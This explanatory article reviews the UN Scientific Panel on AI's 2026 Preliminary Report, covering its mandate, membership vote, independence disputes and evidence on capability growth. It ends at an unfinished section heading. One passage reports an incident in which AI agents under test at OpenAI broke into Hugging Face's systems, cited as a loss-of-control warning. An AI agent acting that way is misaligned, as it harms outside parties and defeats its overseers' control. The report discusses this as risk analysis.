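# The UN Scientific Panel's First Assessment of AI, July 2026

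## What is the UN's scientific panel on AI?

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is the first scientific assessment of artificial intelligence by a standing body of the United Nations. The Panel, made up of 40 experts from 37 countries, published it on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss it. The report covers what AI systems can do and their benefits and harms in fields from medicine and farming to elections and child safety. The Panel's main warning on the day of publication was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel had first met only in March, and its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

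### From an advisory body to a resolution

The idea for the panel came from a temporary UN group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres convened its 39 members, from 33 countries, in October 2023 and gave them twelve months to recommend how countries might govern AI together. The group published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The report's first recommendation, according to the UN's summary, was an international scientific panel to provide "impartial, reliable scientific knowledge about AI".

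Member states took up the proposal in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that they annexed to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact they committed to creating the Panel and a yearly meeting on AI policy called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain then led talks in New York on how the two would work. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, traces the drafting from an outline paper in February 2025 through a first draft in March to a fourth revision in mid-July.

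The UN General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August 2025. Its formal title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), but diplomats cite it as resolution 79/325. The Assembly recorded it as "adopted without vote", which means that none of the 193 members asked for a count. That is weaker support than 193 votes in favour. At the same meeting, according to the UN's account, the United States asked for a count on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it. The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, but six months later it did not do the same for the appointment of the Panel's members.

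### The mandate

The resolution requires the Panel to give governments one summary report a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue. The Panel may also write thematic briefs, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, its co-chairs may update the General Assembly and hear governments' views. The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, so it relies on what companies, universities and institutes have published and does not run its own tests on AI models.

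The Assembly asked for work that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe a problem and the evidence on possible remedies, but may not tell governments which to choose. At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before their release. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and argued that it would politicise the work and spoil its value as evidence. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, said this restraint makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the UN's transcript of the briefing.

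In places, the Panel comes close to recommending policy. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and it suggests that a global fund for AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries. Neither remark is an instruction, but a government that dislikes UN involvement in AI could fairly read both as favoring it.

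The panel's mandate excludes military matters. This limit is in the preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution, and negotiators widened it during drafting. It first appeared in the draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). That draft only described the resolution as focusing on AI "in the non-military domain". In the July draft, negotiators extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept those words.

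The Panel therefore leaves out all military uses of AI, including lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technology in the military domain, so it will not give a full account of AI's serious risks. Its mandate would cover a private group that used AI to help make a pathogen, but not a state weapons programme that used the same model for the same purpose. The Panel lists the first danger among the questions on which evidence is still poor. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), published soon after the resolution passed, pointed out that much AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and that the resolution contains no rule for separating them.

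### The dispute over a link to governments

The hardest argument in the negotiations was over how closely governments should be linked to the experts. The fullest account is *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, 2026). Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, so the account is first-hand but comes from one side. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The public statements fit this account. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the European Union stressed that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, while the Group of 77 and China pointed to the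 "considerable flexibility" it had shown.

Each side had a reasonable case. Governments tend to trust a scientific body that responds to their concerns and may ignore one that doesn't, but a body they can steer loses credibility as science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model many people had in mind, handles this by giving governments defined jobs: helping to set the questions, reviewing drafts and approving the summaries for policymakers. These steps take time, and Oweke puts an IPCC assessment cycle at six to seven years, which would be far too slow for a technology that changes within months. The AI Panel can publish every year because no government has to approve its text, but this also means that no government has endorsed its findings.

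The negotiators largely agreed on two other points. They wanted to limit the UN's own agencies to administrative support and to protect the Panel from the influence of large technology companies, though four of the 40 members have their main job at such a company.

Governments kept a little influence over the Panel. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to their nominations, and they can hold exchanges with the co-chairs in the General Assembly. But they could not agree on how the Panel should work, and Oweke writes that they settled for a vague resolution out of political expediency. It contains no procedure for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts or resolving disagreements among members. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work them out while also producing a first report. In February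 2026, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on their procedures and make them public.

The Assembly may revisit the Panel's terms of reference at its review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for 2027.

### The vote on the 40 members

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) offered no pay and allowed at most two members from any one nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026 because the United States had asked for a recorded vote.

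The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with 2 abstentions (UN, 2026; AP, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members had no recorded vote, so about three-fifths of the full membership voted in favour.

The United States objected mainly on grounds of authority. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a "significant overreach" that went beyond the UN's remit and expertise. She also said, AP reported, that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she complained that the selection had not been transparent. The argument about authority is hard to apply to the Panel itself, which can neither make nor recommend rules, but it is stronger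 against whatever governments might later build on the Panel's findings. The complaint about selection has some merit, because the Panel's *FAQ* lists the criteria, including expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and sex, but not how the reviewers weighed them in cutting 2,600 candidates to 40.

Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and Ukraine saw a potential conflict of interest. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026) and China, backed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

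### The members and their co-chairs

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, and their terms run to February 2029. Their nationalities divide among the UN's five regional groups as follows.

| UN regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
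| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The Panel's members are more widely spread by nationality than by workplace. According to the biographies in *Panel Members*, the member from Senegal teaches at Princeton, the member from Iran at Carnegie Mellon, the member from Egypt in Zürich and the member from Nigeria in Canada. Besides the two Americans, six members hold posts at American universities. This partly reflects where AI research happens, and members who work abroad may know their home countries very well. Still, the Panel's limit of two members per nationality spreads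 influence less than it seems to.

Most of the panel's 40 members are computer scientists. Some build AI systems, and others study their effects on society. The remaining members include a philosopher of technology (Mark Coeckelbergh), a specialist in children's rights online (Sonia Livingstone), a physicist who studies radiation in space (Melahat Bilge Demirköz), a former chief economist of an investment fund (Leslie Teo) and a physician who now works on digital health (Bilal Mateen).

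The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio, of Canada, and Ressa, of the Philippines. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He founded the Montreal research institute Mila and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She has focused for years on how false information online affects democracies.

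### Six terms

Most of the report concerns *foundation models*, which are large AI systems that developers train on broad collections of text, images and code and can then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT runs on one. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called *frontier models*. Training and running them takes *compute*, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres.

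Training a model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. Many companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes them, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A hospital can run it on its own machines and keep its patients' data there, but someone else can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model after publishing it.

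An *AI agent* is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. For example, a chatbot acts as an agent when it books a flight rather than only suggesting one. A *benchmark* is a standard test that researchers use to measure and compare models. One benchmark the Panel relies on is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI.

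## How was the report written, and how independent is the panel?

The Panel produced its *Preliminary Report* in under four months. According to the Panel, after their first meeting on 3 March 2026 the members met more than 60 times online and once in person, for three days. The in-person meeting was held in April in Madrid, where Spain's prime minister welcomed the members to the lower house of parliament (*Remarks by the President of the Government, Pedro Sánchez*, 2026).

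The drafting took less than half of that time. Ressa said at the launch that it took "about a month and a half" and that the figures ran through May, according to the United Nations transcript. On 19 June, twelve days before publication, she and Bengio took questions from governments in the General Assembly, many about the gap between countries that build AI and countries that cannot. The members had help from three people at the United Nations University, who worked on editing and drafting, and from nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office.

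The haste shows in places. In the summary, the Panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy uses 1940 as the comparison year and gives the figure only for the United States. The summary also credits automated chemistry labs with discovering materials ten times faster, while the chapters support only the weaker claim of a tenfold increase in the data the labs produce. No main finding depends on either error, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught both. The Panel describes no outside review, and presents the text as a foundation for later "wider consultation with external experts".

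The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different process, in which working groups would publish their reports as preliminary drafts as soon as the groups had approved them. Outsiders could then have commented on each report before the Panel combined them. The Panel did something similar by calling its whole first report preliminary, but only after governments had received it.

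The findings fall into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability.

The report presents eight findings that cut across the domains, then covers each domain in two to four pages, with a "main takeaway" and a list of key points. Some of the 386 references are the Panel members' own papers, which is normal when leading researchers review their own fields. The Panel does not explain how it searched for studies or why it left some out.

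### What the members agreed to

In a disclaimer, the Panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and says no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The Panel doesn't give a voting rule or say how much agreement counts as broad. Members sign as individuals, so the report doesn't commit their governments or employers.

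At the launch, Ressa made the stronger claim that everything in the report was "the minimum we all agree on". She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", arguing that 40 people from different backgrounds "build toward the center" and that the most contested findings need the most evidence.

There is some evidence that the Panel's members held back in the July report. For example, the Panel is cautious about the risk that someone might use AI to help cause a pandemic, and lists the extent of that risk among the things that science understands poorly. It has also used much stronger language since. In September it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), contains the sentence "the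 traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". But the members had new evidence by then, so the change of tone does not prove that they held back earlier.

Taken literally, though, Ressa's claim does not fit the disclaimer. If any member may reject any sentence, the report cannot be the minimum on which all 40 agree. Negotiation also removes the calmest opinions along with the most alarmed ones, which leaves a text near the centre of the group's views rather than at the minimum, and some members are probably less worried than the text suggests. In September, RedUSERS's *Especialistas de la ONU advierten contra las visiones apocalípticas de la IA* (2026) reported that members of the Panel had warned against apocalyptic views of AI and asked people to separate known risks from unfounded fears. They spoke in the same week as the brief on the Hugging Face incident.

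The report is better read as the middle of the panel's opinion, with a few bolder claims, than as the minimum its members agree on. For example, its main takeaway on AI science is that the field is advancing towards networks of agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". Bengio was much less sure at the launch. He described AI that designs its own successors as one plausible scenario among several, said that progress could stall as early as the next month, and called himself agnostic about how soon such systems might arrive.

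Readers could judge these claims more easily if the Panel graded its confidence in them. The IPCC attaches a level of confidence, from very low to very high, to its main findings, and reserves "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. The AI Panel has no such scale and uses "may" and "likely" in their everyday senses. Near the end of the report, it lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the effects on jobs and on the environment. The list is useful, but it sorts the evidence into only two groups.

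The passages on elections show the problem with not requiring confidence levels. In an early chapter, the Panel writes without qualification that there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI). Fifteen pages later, in a case study on the same subject, it writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference while others dispute this. An adviser who reads only the early chapter will think the claim is settled. If the drafters had been required to give the claim a confidence level, they would have had to decide which version they believed.

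Readers also cannot see which Panel members disagreed. The Panel reports disputes among outside researchers, such as economists whose growth forecasts differ tenfold, but it does not name dissenting members, print minority views or say how many members supported each statement. Readers cannot tell whether a sentence had the support of 39 members or 25, or whether the objectors found it too strong or too weak. This matters because the Panel describes its job as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". Members may be reluctant to contradict an employer or a home government in public, but the Panel could still have printed minority views without names.

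### The evidence dilemma

The Panel says AI is hard to govern mainly because of the *evidence dilemma*, an idea it takes from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but AI changes so quickly that the chance to act may have passed before anyone has firm evidence.

For example, Bengio said at the launch that a study of AI's effect on employment takes one or two years, during which the systems keep improving. By the time the study comes out, many people have stopped using the models it covers. Ressa said that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. A government that waits for firm results is always reacting to an earlier technology, while one that acts on early signs may be responding to a problem that never grows.

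The Panel argues that AI differs from other issues that governments routinely decide under uncertainty because a few companies control the most advanced systems, regulation lags behind, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo. Bengio advised choosing policies that would work in several possible futures. He said that poorer countries will catch up and power will be less concentrated if progress levels off soon, but that the gap will probably widen if progress continues at its present pace.

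That is sensible, but the dilemma doesn't help with the hard part, deciding which early signs to believe. Taken alone, it could justify almost any precaution, and a hasty law can also be hard to reverse. The practical answer is to get good evidence sooner. The Panel suggests more realistic tests, research into how models work internally and monitoring after release, and it considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

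The Panel has the same problem in its own work. Its annual report had figures that were at least a month old when it was published. Thematic briefs are quicker. The one on the Hugging Face incident came out in September as an "advance unedited version", after a breach that summer. But as Oweke notes, briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

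The mandate rules out recommendations, and Bengio defended this rule at the launch. He thinks scientists can establish what AI systems do and what might follow, but governments and the public should settle what people want from AI, because that depends on their values. He said that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted", and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the Panel to keep the two apart.

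A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had also confined itself to describing the science thirty years ago, and "it didn't work". She said many climate scientists had since become advocates and told governments what to do, and asked whether the AI Panel shouldn't be able to do the same. Bengio replied that the UN had given the political task to the Global Dialogue, and that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues argue for policies outside their work for the Panel.

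The climate case shows that describing a danger clearly does not guarantee action, but it does not show that recommendations would have worked better. Governments have ignored much explicit advice on emissions, and the IPCC still does not prescribe policy. The scientists the reporter mentioned became advocates as individuals, as Bengio and Ressa already do. Listeners therefore have to notice which role a co-chair is speaking in. At the launch, Ressa changed roles in the middle of an answer, saying she was speaking "not as a panel chair" when she urged reporters to take the matter to the public if governments failed to act.

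The report does not fully separate truth from preferences. In the domain on human rights and democracy, the Panel writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that spread them. Elsewhere it writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer products. Evidence can show that systems do more damage than single posts, but calling one change the most urgent means ranking harms, which takes a value judgement. Ressa called the passage on content moderation the report's "strongest directional claim". Salvaggio (2026) makes a different criticism in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He argues that the Panel obscures the part people play in what AI does, though he finds it sensible that one sentence traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

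### The comparison with the IPCC

The AI Panel departs from the IPCC on nearly every point of procedure.

| | AI Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | One year | Six to seven years |
| Outside review | None described for the first report | Experts and governments comment on drafts |
| Government approval | None | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| Members' interests | Members must disclose them and keep the disclosure current | Authors disclose them in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them |
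| Confidence levels | No graded scale | Graded scale |

Line-by-line approval means that government delegates must agree on each sentence of the summary. A few determined delegations can weaken a finding, although the scientists keep control of the long chapters behind the summary. But a government that has approved the wording cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. According to Oweke, approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

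A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden compared the Panel with the IPCC. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem" and find it unclear whether the AI Panel's reports pass through a similar filter. The Panel states in its FAQ that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and in the report it claims full discretion over the content.

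Their other doubt, about who sets the agenda, is harder to dismiss. The date of the Global Dialogue sets the Panel's deadline each year, and the Panel writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments could use that offer to choose what the Panel studies without changing its findings. The IPCC also lets governments help set its questions, so this would not be improper in itself, but the AI Panel has no published procedure for accepting or refusing such tasks.

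The lack of draft review seems to be the more serious problem. A few weeks of comment from outside specialists would fit into a yearly cycle and slow the Panel only a little.

### Donors and company posts

The Panel depends on donations. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", which meant no new money, and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions and disclose them. The Panel names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. Its secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its job without them. It publishes no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind, so readers cannot tell whether the Omidyar fund paid for a small part of the work or most of it.

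The fund's name matters because Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Panel discusses. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, quotes this from a disclosure in *The Guardian* and notes that the disclosure did not give the size of the stake.

Several members also work for companies with an interest in the findings. The Panel's membership page confirms these posts:

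- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, and a professor at Stanford.
- Andrei Neznamov, to whose appointment Ukraine objected, is a managing director at Sberbank.
- Román Orús is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Multiverse Computing.

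A few others run or helped found smaller firms. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, but has directed a research laboratory since 2023. The page lists no one with a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

One argument for including such people is that companies know things about their AI systems that outsiders do not, and by the Panel's own count they produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The European Union nevertheless bars employees and contractors of AI providers from the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, points out that members of the EU panel must also make their declarations of interest public. Bengio sits on that panel too, so he is already subject to its stricter rules.

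The UN rule is looser. The General Assembly requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and while they serve, but it does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. The same resolution does call for donations to be made public.

### The dispute over independence

The Umeå essay focuses on this gap. Tucker and colleagues want every member's declaration published, along with the size and terms of each donation. They also want a standing committee that can make a member step aside from a topic. They compare the Panel with the European Medicines Agency, which puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. They do not allege wrongdoing, and write that the missing information "is not evidence of capture". The essay also discloses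 that Virginia Dignum, one of its authors, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has itself received money from Omidyar Network.

Their best argument is that the Panel relies on material from AI developers, even though it warns that developers design most of the tests of their own models. Its case study on dangerous cyber capabilities, for example, rests largely on Anthropic's account of what its own Mythos model could do. The Panel never explains how it allows for a company's interest in the results. It may rely on developers because often nobody else has the data, but that is a reason to label such evidence clearly.

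The essay is less persuasive on the Panel's priorities. Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel puts catastrophic risk first and gives little attention to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of its best-known members. But whole domains of the report deal with human rights, culture and child safety, and there are case studies on mistranslation in medicine and deaths linked to chatbots. They are right that the Panel does not explain how it chose its topics. They also misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members objected to something, whereas the actual wording leaves open how many did.

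A sharper accusation came on 25 September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel is close to donors who financed AI companies the Panel has assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the British news site's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" in its reply. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the investigation, but other sources do record that Omidyar Network bought Anthropic shares, which is a tie of the kind Ahmed describes.

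Any system of declarations will turn up conflicts of interest, so how damaging the UN's admission is depends on whether it dealt with them. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on Bengio's many public roles, Kahl (2026) writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal (staying out of a discussion). If that is right, the UN may have been acknowledging conflicts that it already knew about and had dealt with. Without a list of who stayed out of which discussions, outsiders have to take this on trust.

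Kahl also describes an interest unrelated to company money. LawZero, which Bengio founded, won a British government grant of up to £697,756 for research he leads. He sits on the advisory board of the programme that funds the grant. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing who gets grants, and Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio. Still, a researcher whose organisation works on AI safety has some stake in how seriously governments take AI's dangers, just as a Meta employee has some stake in how governments treat Meta.

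The Panel does have some formal protections. Its members are UN "experts on mission", a legal status with its own rules of conduct, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The drafting staff answer to the Panel on content, although the UN pays them. These rules protect well against a minister or manager who wants a paragraph changed, but less well against the influence of a salary, a shareholding or a research grant, which can sway people without anyone giving an instruction.

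The UN's role is also larger than governments intended. Oweke writes that governments did not want the secretariat housed in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, and the report also lists the office's staff under fundraising and communications. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the scientists because the office has its own policy aims.

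The ties are real and mostly on the record, but so far nobody has published evidence that any of them changed the report. The text itself is ambiguous. The Panel's first example of AI's benefits is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and its short history of open models mentions Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat. Most surveys of the field would include AlphaFold, Llama and Qwen. GigaChat is a less obvious choice, but it appears in a list of models from many regions.

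Other passages are awkward for the same companies. The Panel writes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", that developers of closed models do not yet do enough to prevent misuse, and that developers of open models can do almost nothing about it after release. The Panel would be unlikely to write this if the industry had captured it. Companies could still have had a subtler influence on what the members left out, but only earlier drafts or records of the meetings could reveal that. Publishing the declarations of interest, which already exist, would be an easy first step.

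## How fast does the report say AI is improving?

AI improved quickly on every measure in the *Preliminary Report*, and on some of them the pace has increased since 2024. The Panel writes that progress "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". Ressa was less cautious at the launch, saying of the pace, "It is accelerating," according to the United Nations transcript.

### Scores on fixed tests

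The Panel starts with three benchmarks on which the best scores rose steeply up to May 2026.

| Test | What it contains | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Original problems in advanced mathematics | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |

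GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so random guessing gets about 25%, and the 2023 score of 36% was not far above that. The FrontierMath score excludes the hardest of the test's four levels.

Ressa used Humanity's Last Exam as her example of acceleration, but she gave only two scores. Two scores can show that progress was fast, but it takes at least three to show that it sped up. Percentages also hide how large each step was. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and admits that he had misread such scores. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time while its score hardly moves, and then the score seems to jump.

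Several AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted. The Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems that each require a written proof. This makes it stronger evidence than a multiple-choice test, where a system can guess the right answer.

### Time horizons

Test scores tell an employer little about what a model could do at work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve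 to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the chance of success is exactly one half when t equals h.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person. The horizon is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

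Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, who devised the measure, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2026) that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Panel reprints a chart that shows the horizon doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. At the slower rate, the horizon doubles about 1.8 times a year (12/6.6), which multiplies it by 2^1.8, or about 3.5. At the faster rate, it doubles about 2.6 times a year, which multiplies it by about 6.1. Over two years, the slower rate gives a 12-fold increase and the faster one a 37-fold increase.

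The Panel writes that if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. We can check this using a figure from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). From there, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about eight months at the faster rate and just under a year at the slower one.

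That starting point is very uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval around the 12 hours runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few very long tasks and the best models pass most of the others. METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its measure becomes unreliable just where the Panel's forecast begins. The problem remained in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

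### One index from 40 tests

The second curve in the Panel's chart is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It addresses a common problem with benchmarks, which is that a test cannot separate two models if it is too easy or too hard for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) showed how to join tests of different difficulty into one long scale. The index now combines about 40 tests. Epoch AI explains that a test counts as harder if capable models do badly on it.

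Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If a is 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one four units above it succeeds 98% of the time. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. The units have no meaning of their own, so only comparisons between models or periods are informative.

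On this index, the best models gained 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less reliable because Epoch AI warns that its pre-2023 estimates are highly uncertain.

There is stronger evidence for acceleration than that one comparison, but it covers few kinds of task. In its April study, Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration came with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models for the tasks.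 The Panel cites the study but does not repeat this warning.

### What the curves cannot show about ordinary work

A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot do a professional's full day of work. METR likens its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who start out knowing nothing about the project, and an experienced employee often needs far less time for the same task. The test tasks also come with complete instructions and results that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and quality that someone has to judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

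Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. METR publishes a second horizon for 80% success, which Todd reports had reached three hours by April 2026. Most forecasters hadn't expected that until the end of the year, so progress was fast by the stricter standard too. But few employers would accept an assistant that fails one task in five. METR gives no figure for 99% success because measuring it would require many more tasks.

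### Why fluent text is easier than true text

Models that answer PhD-level questions still confidently state falsehoods. The Panel takes its explanation from "The Fiction Machine", a 2025 article by Léon Bottou and Panel member Bernhard Schölkopf. By learning to predict the next piece of a text, a language model picks up whole sentences and ways to alter them, such as changing a verb's tense, moving an event to another place or replacing one name with another.

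Replacing a name, place or year usually leaves a sentence fluent but is far less likely to leave it true. For example, "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" is true, but it becomes false if Albert Einstein's name replaces hers. If a sentence contains a name, a place and a year, each with 20 plausible options, the model can produce 8,000 fluent versions, of which perhaps a handful are true. The Panel concludes that readers should not take confident wording as a sign of accuracy.

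This explains well why errors are hard to spot, but not how common they are, and the Panel gives no figures on whether models now make fewer of them. The explanation also covers only the first stage of training. In later stages, developers can reward correct answers wherever a program can check them, which would help explain why mathematics and code have improved so quickly. At the launch, Bengio said developers could focus much more on honest and factual answers, though this may not be the most profitable way to build AI.

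### Spending and revenue

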